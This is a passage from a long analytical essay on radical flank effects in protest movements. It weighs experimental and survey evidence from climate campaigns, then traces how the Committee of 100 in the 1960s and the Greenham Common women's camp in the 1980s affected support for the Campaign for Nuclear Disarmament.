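The French findings about the movement and its policies resemble earlier results from two members of Simpson's team. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Extreme protests, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property, reduced support for the movement in all six experiments. In five, they also reduced support for the movement's central cause.

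These results seem to conflict with Simpson's, but the two studies asked about different groups. Feinberg and colleagues asked about the movement whose members had carried out the protest. Simpson and colleagues asked about a separate organization they had introduced, with its own name and a peaceful record. People may well judge a movement by a protest when they know little else about it, but distinguish between groups once they hear of a peaceful one. If so, association with militants is less of a risk for a moderate group that the public already recognizes than for a moderate wing that few people have heard of.

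Researchers disagree about whether militant protest hurts the cause. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes a study by Nylund and colleagues of 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. The study compared responses to a peaceful rally with responses to a protest in which activists blockaded and spray-painted property. The militant protest made people think worse of the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it lowered support for the wider climate movement or for climate action. Samples of this size could easily miss a modest drop in support.

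Violence by radicals ought to increase moderates' guilt by association, because it gives people more reason to condemn anyone connected with it. Chamberlain and Madsen's 2025 review of research on flank effects, as summarized in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that many studies reported gains for moderates. A negative effect seemed more likely when radicals used violence, and the backlash often spread to moderates. Moderates could benefit even if the public disliked the radicals, as long as people understood the radicals' concerns and did not think they had crossed a moral boundary.

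Studies of real events give some support to the idea that militant protest can reduce support for moderate groups. Dasch and colleagues cite research which found that an unexpected riot reduced support for Barcelona's anti-austerity movement, and that the US Green Party won fewer votes near acts of environmental sabotage. The Green Party result is especially relevant because voters seem to have punished a moderate organization for sabotage it didn't commit.

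But violence alone can't explain why moderates lose support, because they didn't lose it in Simpson's and Dasch's experiments, where the radical flanks were violent or close to it. One likely reason is that the experimenters told participants plainly which group had done what. After a real riot, witnesses, journalists and politicians argue about who was responsible, and the moderates' opponents have an incentive to blame the moderates.

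News coverage of climate protest shows how militant groups can affect public views of moderate ones without any violence. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examined three years of British press reports. Newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil far more often than Friends of the Earth or Greenpeace, but mostly in articles about civil unrest and crime. The *Daily Mail* used the term "eco-zealots" in 32 percent of its articles about Just Stop Oil over two years. The government and right-leaning newspapers also tried to damage the Labour Party, which is much more moderate than any climate group, by linking it to Just Stop Oil.

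German newspapers distinguished more clearly between climate groups. University of Hamburg researchers compared coverage of Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, with coverage of Fridays for Future, the school strike movement. Newspapers mainly presented Last Generation in terms of extremism and criminality, but usually included Fridays for Future's demands when they covered it. Right-wing populist outlets, however, tended to criminalize climate protest of every kind, which would have given their readers little help in telling the groups apart.

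### The Just Stop Oil surveys

Researchers were able to look for a flank effect during a real campaign when Just Stop Oil blockaded the M25, the motorway around London. From 7 to 11 November 2022, activists stopped traffic by climbing the gantries above the road, often only one or two at a time. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November.

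The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, the moderate organization, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and the share who supported its goals rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent.

Social Change Lab had no control group, because anyone in Britain could have heard about the blockades. The UN climate conference COP27 also ran from 6 to 18 November and could have improved the standing of environmental organizations by itself. Social Change Lab therefore compared changes among respondents. Each extra point of growth in awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with an extra 0.09-point rise in support for Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and an extra 0.14-point rise in identification with it (p = 0.004).

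These estimates imply a very small effect on the country as a whole. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and multiplying that by 0.09 gives a gain in support for Friends of the Earth of about 0.02 points. Average support rose by 0.06 points. So even if greater awareness caused the whole 0.02-point gain, about two thirds of the rise came from something else, and COP27 is an obvious possible cause.

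It is also uncertain whether awareness of Just Stop Oil was the cause. People who followed the news more closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change. Social Change Lab replies that if COP27 coverage explained the pattern, support for climate policies might also have risen with awareness of Just Stop Oil, and it did not. This is a fair point, but climate news could make people fonder of a familiar environmental charity without changing their views on policy.

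Self-reported awareness is an unreliable measure. In the second survey, 92 percent of respondents claimed to have heard of Just Stop Oil, but around 60 percent also claimed to know an organization that didn't exist, according to Social Change Lab's reply to a reader's question. The survey may also have produced some of the effect by describing both groups and including questions about them together, which invites the comparison the researchers wanted to detect.

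The blockade had no detectable effect on people's willingness to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab had found greater willingness to act after Just Stop Oil's April 2022 campaign, which targeted oil depots. The organization suggests that the public may see disrupting the oil industry as more legitimate than disrupting ordinary drivers. As they heard more about the protests, sceptics seemed to become less supportive of climate policies and sympathizers more supportive, but this polarization was not statistically significant in the before-and-after comparison.

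Markus Ostarek and colleagues later published the same surveys of 1,415 people as a journal article, so the article doesn't count as a second piece of evidence. It reaches the same main conclusion, that greater awareness of a radical group can raise support for a moderate one within two weeks. Berglund and colleagues write that surveys around real events have supported the flank effect "to a very small extent", which seems about right.

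### From a news story to a long campaign

CND and the Committee of 100 worked side by side for about eight years, and the Greenham camp lasted nineteen. But participants in Simpson's, Dasch's and Kane's experiments answered questions within minutes of reading about the moderate and radical groups. None of these researchers varied the delay, although Simpson and colleagues suggested that a delay might lead people to associate the two groups instead of comparing them.

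The best evidence on how long these effects last comes from Germany. The study *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of Last Generation increased, support for Fridays for Future rose in the short term in news articles and in comments on left-leaning outlets, but fell in comments on right-leaning outlets. The study did not find these patterns over longer periods. Commenters are an unusual group, but the result suggests that each protest may produce a brief reaction whose direction depends on the audience.

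In Germany, support for the climate movement fell from 68 percent in 2021 to 34 percent two years later, according to More in Common surveys reported in Clean Energy Wire's *Support for climate movement halves as Germans reject street blockades*. That drop would far outweigh any gain of the size seen in the experiments. Each blockade might have led more people to associate the whole movement with militant protest. But the surveys had no control group, so the drop might have other causes. They also asked about the movement as a whole rather than about Fridays for Future.

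The experiments used unfamiliar organizations, so a paragraph of text could easily change people's minds about them. By 1961 many British newspaper readers already had an opinion of CND, which should have been harder to shift in either direction. The Committee's sit-downs were also far milder than throwing stones at cars, so they did less to make CND look moderate by comparison and gave the public less reason for disgust.

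Telling the groups apart would have been harder in 1961 than in an experiment. Russell had led both groups, they shared a central demand, and the same people often took part in the protests of both. A newspaper reader might have thought of them all as ban-the-bomb marchers. CND publicly separated itself by insisting on legal methods, which should favour comparison, but its conference made the distinction less clear by praising the law-breakers.

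## The Committee of 100 and competition for members within the British movement

Militant and moderate groups also compete for people and money. A militant wing can enlarge a movement by attracting people who find petitions and legal marches boring, and some of these recruits may later join the marches. But it can also take volunteers, well-known leaders, donations and press attention away from the moderate wing. The Committee of 100's effect on CND depended largely on whether people joined its sit-downs as well as CND's marches or instead of them.

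Membership figures would be the obvious way to tell whether the Committee of 100 drew supporters away from CND, but CND had no national membership until 1966, according to Connexions. Greer (1963), in *Tremble, Dammit!*, a hostile history of the movement published in the Spectator, complained that anyone who claimed to support CND counted as a supporter and that CND could expel nobody. The remaining evidence is mainly crowd estimates, which vary widely, and participants' recollections.

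### The break of 1960

CND's leaders were arguing about law-breaking well before the Committee of 100 existed. In December 1958 the Direct Action Committee tried to enter a missile base at North Pickenham in Norfolk, and a national newspaper accused CND of sabotage. Canon Collins publicly dissociated CND from the protest, which angered many supporters, according to Peace News. CND's executive then promised that, as far as possible, it would neither repudiate civil disobedience nor associate itself with it.

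At CND's first annual conference, in March 1959, the executive threatened to resign together if delegates passed a motion in favour of civil disobedience. The motion lost by 109 votes to 77, according to *‘If at first you don’t succeed ...’* (Bulkeley, Goodwin and colleagues, 1981), a history of the campaign from a far-left journal. A year later the conference agreed that CND members could take part in direct action.

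Collins believed that law-breaking by CND would "alienate its potential supporters, not only in the Labour movement but outside it". He had helped run a campaign against the death penalty in the mid-1950s, in which a small committee of eminent people lobbied Parliament and won a law restricting hanging. Milan Rai, the editor of Peace News, writes on ZNetwork that Collins wanted CND to be a similar committee and to concentrate on changing Labour's policy.

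The two approaches could work side by side. In January 1960 the Direct Action Committee sat down at the Harrington missile base in Northamptonshire while Collins led a legal CND march past it. But the Direct Action Committee estimated that it had only about 1,600 active supporters who could travel to London and back in a day. Russell also thought its protests were too often a way for individuals to salve their consciences. When Ralph Schoenman visited him in mid-1960 and proposed mass civil disobedience, Russell took up the idea.

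Russell complained that newspapers were losing interest in CND, but he also argued that politicians, officials and the press were misleading voters about nuclear weapons, so that ordinary persuasion had little chance. He thought that most people wrongly felt powerless. If everyone who opposed the government's policy joined in mass civil disobedience, he wrote, they "could render governmental folly impossible". A few thousand people sitting in a road can get into the newspapers, but it would take vastly more to stop a government from carrying out its defence policy.

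Russell planned to launch the Committee of 100 after the Labour Party conference at Scarborough in October 1960, which he hoped would vote for unilateral disarmament. According to CND, he had wanted to speak in support of direct action at a rally in September, but others dissuaded him because it might affect the vote. Then someone mistakenly sent an invitation to join the Committee to John Connell, a Conservative military historian. Connell gave it to the press, and the Evening Standard published the story on 28 September, just before the conference. Russell had not told Collins about the plan. Collins called the Committee's formation "the greatest possible mistake", since CND was making good progress by legal means.

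Labour backed CND's position despite the leak, although one of the two unilateralist motions passed by only 43,000 votes out of about 6.5 million. Russell and Collins managed to agree on a joint statement, dated 6 October, but Russell wrote his resignation letter on 21 October, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 132431* (2021). The Committee held its first meeting the next day.

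Collins and Russell disagreed partly about what the Labour conference vote would achieve. If the resolution was likely to become government policy, Collins had good reason to fear that sit-downs would alienate the trade unions that had made it possible. But Gaitskell had told the conference that he would fight the decision. Russell wanted the Committee to win wider public support after the vote, which makes sense if the resolution alone could not bind a reluctant leader.

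Later events justified that doubt. Labour's 1964 election manifesto criticized Polaris, but the new Labour government bought it anyway. This weakened the case for relying on Labour, but it doesn't show that sit-downs were a better way to change policy.

### From Whitehall to Wethersfield

The Committee's first sit-down, outside the Ministry of Defence on 18 February 1961, disappointed its organizers because it was so peaceful. "We do not want forever to be tolerated by the police," Russell said the next day. The table lists the main sit-downs that followed, based on Bulkeley and colleagues, Rai, and *Chronology*, a detailed history of the movement's protests. It gives ranges for turnout where these sources disagree, probably because some count only the people who sat down and others include people who marched in support.

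| Date | Place | People taking part | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February 1961 | Ministry of Defence, London | 1,200 to 4,000 | 0 |
| 29 April 1961 | Whitehall, London | 2,000 to 5,000 | 862 |
| 17 September 1961 | Trafalgar Square, London | 12,000 | 1,314 |
| 16–17 September 1961 | Holy Loch, Scotland | No estimate | 351 |
| 9 December 1961 | Wethersfield and six other places | 2,200 to 6,000 | At least 850 |
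| 24 March 1962 | Parliament Square, London | 1,172 | 1,172 |
| 9 September 1962 | Air Ministry, London | Cancelled | None |

Most of the people arrested in April paid modest fines instead of going to prison. This made it easier for people with jobs and families to take part, but it also left the Committee far from filling the jails.

The sit-downs took press attention from CND even at CND's own events. At the end of the Easter march in 1961, which drew perhaps 150,000 people, Schoenman led about 500 of them to the American Embassy. Bulkeley and colleagues write that the next day's publicity was all about the arrests there and at a nearby police station. Greer also wrote that Russell and the Committee got most of the movement's publicity in 1961, except during the march. This shared claim is more believable because Greer and Bulkeley's group had opposite views of the militants.

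But some of that publicity reached CND. Bulkeley and colleagues say that much of the public regarded CND and the sit-downs as the same thing. Hansard for 10 April 1962 records an MP making a similar mistake, asking what it had cost to police a demonstration "by the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament" in Parliament Square on 24 March, which was the Committee's sit-down. CND could gain recognition from such confusion, but it also got the blame for protests it had not organized.

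After September 1961 the Committee changed its aim. Many of its famous original members had stopped taking part, and 51 new members joined. Former members of the Direct Action Committee, who formed the core of the new group, wanted to confront the state, not just get press coverage. They planned sit-downs at several bases for 9 December, including a mass walk onto the unfenced airfield at Wethersfield in Essex.

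The Committee called for 50,000 people to come to Wethersfield. The authorities fenced the whole 7.5-mile perimeter and brought in about 5,000 Royal Air Force personnel and 900 police. About 600 people sat down. CND quotes one of the Committee's leading members, who was already describing it before the end of the year as "a group isolated from the general body of public opinion and feeling".

### The Official Secrets trial and the loss of support

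The day before the Wethersfield protest, police began arresting the Committee's organizers under the Official Secrets Act. Six of them stood trial in London in February 1962 for conspiracy and incitement. The court convicted all six and sentenced Michael Randle, Terry Chandler, Trevor Hatton, Pat Pottle and Ian Dixon to 18 months each and Helen Allegranza to 12. Russell insisted he was equally responsible, but this time the authorities ignored him, according to McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off*.

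The prosecutions made the Committee more cautious about bases. In January it rejected, by 32 votes to 12, a proposal from Pat Arrowsmith, a leading direct-action campaigner, to return to Wethersfield. During the trial it held only legal protests. But on 24 March police still arrested 1,172 people in Parliament Square, almost as many as in Trafalgar Square the previous September. The threat of a long sentence seems to have deterred people from entering bases more than from sitting down in London, where they could usually expect a fine.

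That was the Committee's last mass sit-down in central London. In June only about 500 people came to Holy Loch, half the number the organizers expected. The Committee then asked for 7,000 pledges for a sit-down at the Air Ministry on 9 September. With a week to go it had received 3,900, and it called off the protest. It had required only 2,000 pledges in 1961, so it could probably have held a sit-down that was respectable by its original standard. It held a legal rally two weeks later instead, and about 2,000 people came.

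Both wings of the movement demonstrated during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the crisis also embarrassed them. Arrowsmith and another activist, Wendy Butlin, flew to the west of Ireland because they expected a nuclear war, which the press found very funny. The actress Vanessa Redgrave, one of the Committee's best-known supporters, said in November that she had not backed it for months because some of its members were violent in spirit. Redgrave and Russell resigned in January 1963.

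### The Spies for Peace and the departures from CND

Some members of the Committee thought it had become too tame. In February 1963 eight of them wrote a paper called *Beyond Counting Arses*, which dismissed the sit-downs as "a ritual pas-de-deux with the police" and discouraged collaboration with CND. Ten days later, four men drove to Berkshire to look for a secret bunker from which officials would have governed part of the country after a nuclear attack. They found it, and the only locked door inside was flimsy, according to Carroll (2010) in *Danger! Official Secret*.

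The historian Sam Carroll, who interviewed four of the people involved, describes how they became the Spies for Peace. Another party went back to the bunker to copy documents, and just before the 1963 Easter march the group posted 3,000 copies of a pamphlet about its findings to newspapers, politicians and campaigners. The march happened to pass within a few miles of the bunker, and hundreds or thousands of marchers, depending on the source, ignored CND's stewards and went to see it.

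The episode brought the march a lot of publicity, which Bulkeley and colleagues believe increased the crowd on the last day. The episode also widened the split. Collins condemned the Spies on television, and CND officers tore the back page off thousands of copies of *Sanity*, CND's own newspaper, because it carried the bunker's details. Much of the movement regarded the story as its best in years.

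Several prominent people left CND's governing bodies in 1963, but most had reasons besides civil disobedience. The Labour politicians Michael Foot, Judith Hart and Anthony Greenwood gave up their places on CND's National Council. According to Morrison's *Cycles of Protest in the Post-War British Peace Movement* (1986), they said the public no longer cared much about the bomb. Labour was also trying to unite before the 1964 election, which gave its politicians a reason to avoid an old party quarrel.

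Five members of the executive left that September. The Spectator's *Out from Under* said that the dispute was less about breaking the law than about which causes to support. That summer the Committee had organized demonstrations against a visit by the Greek royal family, and CND had reluctantly given them official approval. Arthur Goss, one of the five, did not want CND to become an "umbrella" for all kinds of protest. The militants contributed to the split by pushing to widen the agenda, but moderates might well have stayed if the Committee had limited itself to sit-down protests against the bomb.

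Collins resigned as chairman in April 1964. He blamed the Committee for disunity and called for a "complete repudiation of neo-Tolstoian anarchy within CND". According to Morrison, he was also unhappy that the British movement had so little to do with campaigners elsewhere in Europe. His resignation is good evidence that the militants had made CND harder to lead, but weaker evidence that they had driven away its ordinary supporters, since he had been at odds with many of those supporters for years.

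### Attendance at the Easter marches

Attendance at CND's Easter march is the closest thing to a yearly measure of its support. The table combines estimates of the crowd at the end of each march from CND, Bulkeley and colleagues, *Chronology* and an old article republished by the New Statesman (2026).

| Year | Estimated crowd |
|---|---|
| 1958 | 8,000 to 10,000 |
| 1959 | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| 1960 | 30,000 to 100,000 |
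| 1961 | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| 1962 | 40,000 to 150,000 |
| 1963 | 80,000 |
| 1964 | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| 1966 | 15,000 |

The New Statesman called 40,000 the most conservative estimate for 1962, so it should not be compared with the organizers' figure of 150,000 for 1961. Comparing figures from a single source is safer. *Chronology* shows the crowd rising from 100,000 in 1960 to 150,000 in 1962, then dropping to 80,000 in 1963 and 20,000 in 1964. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the organizers cut the main march to one day in 1964. The shorter march may have attracted fewer people, or the organizers may have shortened it because interest was falling.

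CND's marches and the Committee's sit-downs were both at their largest in 1961 and 1962, which fits poorly with the idea that the Committee emptied the marches. If the Committee had mainly been taking CND's supporters, CND should have shrunk as the Committee grew and recovered after the Committee weakened. Instead, CND's largest falls came after the cancelled sit-down of September 1962. Peers (1963), in *The Impasse of CND*, was already writing about the "disintegration of the Committee of 100" before that year's Easter march.

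The Committee was also too small to have caused the decline by drawing supporters away. Its biggest London protest attracted about 12,000 people, many of whom probably also went on CND's marches. According to *Chronology*, the Easter crowd fell by 70,000 between 1962 and 1963 alone.

However, a group can take valuable people from its ally without taking many. Bulkeley and colleagues say that a large part of the movement's core of committed activists supported direct action. Arrowsmith and Michael Scott, a clergyman who had launched the Committee with Russell, resigned from CND in July 1962 because they believed its leaders would not carry out a conference decision to campaign among workers. Losing a few organizers like these may have hurt CND more than losing several thousand marchers. Counts of CND's local groups might have shown this, but the only full count is from spring 1960, when it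 had 500 adult, 160 youth and 100 college groups. Bulkeley and colleagues call that the height of CND's organization. If they are right, CND's local strength stopped growing at least a year before its marches did.

The evidence about money is even thinner. According to Bulkeley and colleagues, CND had an annual budget of about £30,000 in 1961 and by 1963 was struggling to keep up spending of £1,000 a month. Some donors may have switched to the Committee, but by 1963 the Committee was losing support too, so it probably did not get most of the missing money.

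### Signs that the sit-downs helped CND

CND's supporters didn't treat the Committee simply as a rival. The 1961 conference praised all three groups only five months after Russell's resignation. When the Direct Action Committee marched from London to Holy Loch that spring, people along the way formed several new CND groups, according to *Chronology*. This is the clearest case of a positive radical flank effect on CND's membership, although it involved only a few groups and the march was mostly legal.

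The Committee also seems to have attracted some people whom CND would have struggled to recruit. For *'Fill the jails'*, Carroll (2011) interviewed 24 former members and found that many came from left-wing or anarchist backgrounds and wanted to challenge the authorities instead of petitioning them. Some belonged to both the Committee and CND. The interviewees were willing to talk about the Committee nearly fifty years later, so they were probably more committed than the average person who sat down in Trafalgar Square. Someone who paid a fine and went home may have been much more like a typical CND marcher.

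Bulkeley and colleagues go further and argue that publicity from the sit-downs "must have contributed greatly" to the size of the 1961 and 1962 marches. This is plausible for the 1962 march, which followed the mass arrests of autumn 1961. It is less plausible for the 1961 march, because the Committee had held only one sit-down by then, at which police arrested nobody. CND's march had also been growing quickly before the Committee existed, and the Berlin crisis and new nuclear tests gave people other reasons to march in 1962.

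### Did the Committee cause CND's decline?

Whether law-breaking lost CND the Labour Party's support, as Collins feared, is a separate question. The shopworkers' union gave up unilateral disarmament in March 1961, before police had made any arrests at the Committee's London sit-downs. Its leader had helped to draft a compromise under which Britain would give up its own bomb but stay in NATO, which relied on American nuclear weapons. Eleven unions with about 1.5 million conference votes eventually switched sides.

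The Scarborough majority had been fragile. Union leaders cast their members' votes as a block, and the large transport workers' union had come to support unilateral disarmament largely because Frank Cousins, who favored it, happened to become the union's leader. Within two weeks of the vote, Gaitskell's allies had begun organizing to reverse it. The sit-downs may have helped them portray CND as irresponsible, but Labour would probably have changed its policy back anyway.

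Labour's reversal then hurt both wings by leaving CND without a realistic way to change government policy, though at first it may have helped the Committee. Bulkeley and colleagues say that frustration at the coming defeat drew people to the September 1961 sit-down. If so, the moderates' failure strengthened the militants, which is the reverse of the effect Collins feared.

Fear of nuclear war also declined at about the same times as attendance at the marches. Six months after the Cuban crisis, around the time of the smaller 1963 march, a Gallup poll cited by Connexions found public worry about nuclear weapons at its lowest since 1957. The test ban treaty came that August, too late to explain the smaller crowd at Easter, but it could well explain part of the much larger fall by 1964. Young activists then turned to protesting against the Vietnam War. The Committee dissolved in 1968, amid what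 NZPA-Reuter's *Protesters Disband* described as a general decline in membership and funds across the peace groups, and by 1971 CND had 2,047 members.

Morrison puts more of the blame on the militants. She argues that people protest when the benefits of taking part outweigh the drawbacks, and that radical tactics added to the drawbacks without bringing any success on policy. The Committee's image attracted younger people but alienated many older members of CND. Her argument explains the Committee's own decline well, since its supporters faced fines and possibly prison. It is less convincing for CND, whose marches remained legal, though the scuffles at the end of the 1962 march and the 72 arrests at the end of the 1963 march could have put off families who had enjoyed the 1960 march.

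Participants blamed each other's leaders and often their own. Peggy Duff, CND's organizing secretary, wrote in a memoir quoted by ZNetwork that too many of CND's leaders lacked the imagination or courage "to accept and lead the movement as it was". She criticized the members just as harshly for wanting to stay respectable while challenging the establishment. In her view, this contradiction killed the movement. If she was right, the problem lay with many of CND's own supporters and would have existed without the Committee of 100.

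Researchers also disagree about whether internal changes caused the Committee's decline. The political theorist Frank Myers argued in 1971 that it declined because younger, less manageable activists replaced its experienced leaders. Carroll doubts that the evidence shows this but agrees that the Committee became more anarchist from 1962. The change in leadership coincided with prosecutions and a failed protest at Wethersfield, either of which could have reduced the Committee's support.

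The historian Richard Taylor, whose book *Against the Bomb* is a major study of the period, thought every part of the movement had an inadequate strategy. *CND First Time Around* (Anderson, 1988) cites his view that the direct actionists lacked "ultimate political coherence" and had too few people and resources for their aims. Taylor also believed the movement as a whole made nonviolent direct action a common form of protest in Britain. That would count as a lasting success for the militants, but later movements benefited from it more than the CND of the 1960s did.

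The Committee probably declined along with CND and made CND's decline somewhat worse. It damaged relations between leaders and helped to push Collins out, but the loss of the Labour vote and the easing of international tension would have shrunk CND anyway. It is hard to say how much the quarrels added to the decline. Anderson found that when CND revived in the 1980s, it kept "the wire-cutters as well as the lobbyists" in one organization and had nothing like the earlier split over direct action, though this sometimes meant adopting bland policies that everyone could accept.

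## Greenham Common, press coverage and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament

Militants can often get a movement into the news after reporters have lost interest in its legal marches, but the reporters may then write about the militants instead of the weapons. Both happened at Greenham Common. By 1984 nearly everyone in Britain had heard of the women's peace camp, but many newspaper stories about it focused on the mud, the women's marriages and lesbianism. Whether CND benefited depended on how many members the camp brought it and whether people who disliked the camp blamed CND.

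### From a march to a women's camp

Ann Pettitt, who had the idea of marching to Greenham, thought her local CND branch was doing too little. She feared a "re-run of the CND campaigns of the sixties", according to *Widening the web* (McDonald, 2017), a history that draws heavily on CND's archives. She and three friends from CND planned a 110-mile walk from Cardiff to the base for late summer 1981. CND's executive showed little interest, but after repeated requests it sent them £250. About forty people, mostly women, set off under the name Women for Life on Earth.

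The marchers wanted a televised debate with the government about the missiles, but newspapers largely ignored them. So on 5 September four women went ahead of the march and chained themselves to the base's fence, a tactic they took from the suffragettes. The marchers then refused to go home. The camp grew out of this attempt to get press coverage, and Russell had turned to sit-downs twenty years earlier for much the same reason.

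The camp's pamphlet, *Greenham Factor*, dates the decision to exclude men to 1 February 1982 and describes it as part of the women's plan for dealing with eviction. Men could still visit during the day. Pettitt, who was not there at the time, said the men were excluded because they had outstayed their welcome and avoided the housework. She had decided against advertising a women-only march in 1981 because she thought it would alienate men, as well as women who were wary of feminism.

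The authorities evicted the camp twice in 1982, and each time the women set up again nearby. On 12 December at least 30,000 women joined hands around the nine-mile fence and hung baby clothes and family photographs on it. This was twice the number expected, according to Romalis's *Carrying Greenham Home*, a study of the camp's London supporters. At daybreak on New Year's Day 1983, women climbed the fence and danced on top of the missile silos, where police arrested 44 of them.

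Publicity had a drawback even for the dance at the silos. *Tactics and technology* (Feigenbaum, 2008) draws on the recollections of Gwyn Kirk, a camper who wrote about the dance. After much discussion, a couple of women persuaded journalists in London to drive sixty miles in the early hours without telling them all the details. Television stations around the world showed the dance, but the reporters' headlights and camera flashes alerted the guards, and Kirk believed this was why police caught two women at the fence.

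### How the newspapers changed their tone

Ruth Wallsgrove, a journalist who sometimes stayed at the camp, reviewed its press coverage in May 1984 for *Greenham Inside and out*, a set of articles in the feminist magazine Spare Rib. She found that the right-wing newspapers had been condescending but fairly kind about the first encirclement, calling it "moving" but "misguided". The Daily Express reassured its readers that respectable women far outnumbered the "strident, loudmouthed feminists". Wallsgrove counted an average of five uses of "Mrs" per story.

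On 11 December 1983 almost 50,000 women surrounded the base again, this time holding up mirrors to it. The Express now wrote about "harpies", and the Sun about "hysterical bands of harridans".

The change had begun long before the second encirclement. In January 1983 the Express and the Daily Mail covered the divorce of Helen John, a camper with five children, and quoted her husband's complaint that she had turned from a housewife into a fervent feminist. In August the Express called the camp a "slatternly, disease-prone tip". On 7 November, a week before the first missiles arrived, the Sun published "Meet the Greenham Manhaters", a report by a woman it had sent to the camp as a visitor, which claimed that four in five campers were lesbians. These extracts suggest that regular readers learned much more about the campers' private lives than about cruise missiles.

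The women's role as mothers had won them sympathy, but it also gave hostile papers something to attack. The Daily Mirror generally praised the campers for making sacrifices for their children. The Sun told them in August 1983 that they had a duty to the families they had left behind.

Friendly coverage could also be more about the protesters than the missiles. The Guardian supported the camp and sometimes printed details of upcoming protests or supplies the women needed, which brought in visitors and money. But Feigenbaum argues that the paper focused on the respectable mothers and overlooked the camp's more radical women. When the Mirror's Anne Robinson visited in November 1983, she tried to correct what she called a distorted public image, largely by assuring readers that most of the campers were ordinary women.

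Wallsgrove chose quotations to illustrate her argument and did not count the hostile stories in each year, so her review can't show how large the change was. The criminologist Alison Young later examined the same newspapers in her book *Femininity in Dissent*. According to Feigenbaum's summary, Young found that the tabloids at first gave the protests some support, but then went from portraying the women as noble housewives to portraying them as bad mothers living in filth. The headlines are hard to interpret any other way, although two sympathetic writers could have overlooked the same evidence.

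The reason the newspapers changed is less clear. The protests had become more confrontational. After the first encirclement, a senior police officer said that hundreds of women had committed arrestable offences but had not been "vindictive or malicious". At Halloween 1983, women dressed as witches took down more than three miles of the fence. The camp's membership had also changed. The sociologist Sasha Roseneil studied 35 Greenham women and found that 10 percent of those who joined in 1981 identified as lesbian, compared with 67 percent of those who joined in 1983. The groups were very small, but the percentages suggest that the tabloids were making a scandal out of a real change. Newspapers that supported the missiles also had more reason to discredit the protesters once the missiles had arrived.

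The women could influence the amount of press coverage they got more easily than the kind. In May 1983 Pettitt and Karmen Cutler, another of the march's organizers, went to Moscow and brought an independent Soviet peace activist to a meeting with the official Soviet Peace Committee, whose vice-chair walked out. They wanted to show that they were not Soviet stooges. According to *From Greenham Common to Red Square*, a history of these visits, the British press gave Women for Life on Earth favourable coverage only when the group embarrassed the Soviet government.

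*Disrupting the media frame at Greenham Common* divides the camp's history into early years of intense coverage and later years of media silence. Militant protest apparently loses its novelty, as legal marches had.

### CND's worries about the camp

CND itself now supported nonviolent direct action, so it could hardly object to the camp simply because the women broke the law, but its leaders doubted how much such action could achieve. *Letter from Christine Kings, Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, containing Peace Canvas materials* (Kings, 1982), sent to colleagues eight days after the first encirclement, included a draft guide to door-to-door canvassing. "Demonstrations can be quickly forgotten," the guide warned. "Civil disobedience can be suppressed." It added that CND did not control the mass media, and concluded that members should talk to people at home. The draft followed a strategy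 that CND's conference had adopted in November, so it was not a judgment on the encirclement. It also said that preparations for nonviolent resistance to cruise missiles were under way.

CND then tried to share in the camp's success. At Easter 1983 some 70,000 people formed a human chain about 14 miles long from Greenham Common, past Aldermaston, to the weapons factory at Burghfield. CND's staff had expected some controversy, but according to McDonald the reaction was much worse. Some people wrote in to accuse CND of condoning what the women did at Greenham, and others accused it of sabotaging them.

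That spring CND's magazine, *Sanity*, printed a three-part debate about the women's peace movement. Annie Tunnicliffe wrote that she had sometimes found "more sisterhood in a bus queue". The magazine reported that nine out of ten letters agreed with her, though annoyed readers may be more likely to write in. Another contributor, Sue Spiller, feared that because the camp was women-only, the public would see it as a separate campaign and think the movement had split.

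Being seen as separate might have made CND look more sensible by comparison. But Spiller was thinking about the strength of the whole movement, and a movement that looks divided may well seem weaker.

In a July 1983 interview with the magazine *Woman's World*, CND's chair, Joan Ruddock, said that the press tried to smear the movement "by concentrating on its more extreme wings". She praised the Greenham women's courage and called them a small but significant part of the campaign, but complained that newspapers ignored the thousands of people who worked for disarmament "in more orthodox ways". This came close to describing the camp as a radical flank. Ruddock was trying to keep the camp within the movement while making clear that most of the movement was different.

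CND had no power over the camp. On 25 October its general secretary, the Catholic priest Bruce Kent, went to Greenham to propose a torchlit vigil there in December for both men and women. The women turned him down. In November CND's executive admitted that the dispute over women-only protests had reached an "impasse" and left the matter to the annual conference, which voted to support the women's independent actions.

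The Sun blamed CND for the Greenham women despite their independence from it. On 13 December it wrote that if Kent and Neil Kinnock, the Labour leader, really respected democracy, they would tell the women to go home. Kent had just failed to persuade the same women to let men attend a vigil.

McDonald believes that by 1984 few members of the public distinguished between CND and Greenham. In market research that CND commissioned that year, people who sympathized with CND deplored the way the media treated the women, while unsympathetic people showed "a very strong prejudice" against them. The camp may have turned the second group against CND, or they may have disliked CND already and disliked the camp for the same reasons. One CND member wrote to *Sanity* that the Greenham women had become "our biggest liability".

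But CND would have had enemies in the press even without the camp. The Daily Telegraph called CND a "vehicle for Russian foreign policy", an accusation unrelated to Greenham. Some of the hostility that CND's members blamed on the camp would probably have arisen anyway, on other grounds.

### The camp's refusal to be CND's auxiliary

Many of the women did not accept that their job was to help CND. Cutler later said of her group, "we weren't CND, we didn't conform". Another camper, Jean Freer, burned 5,000 copies of a newsletter about Greenham because she disliked CND's editing of it, although other women told her off. Beth Junor wrote in her memoir that the peace movement's leaders treated the women as "tokens to be cashed in when needed".

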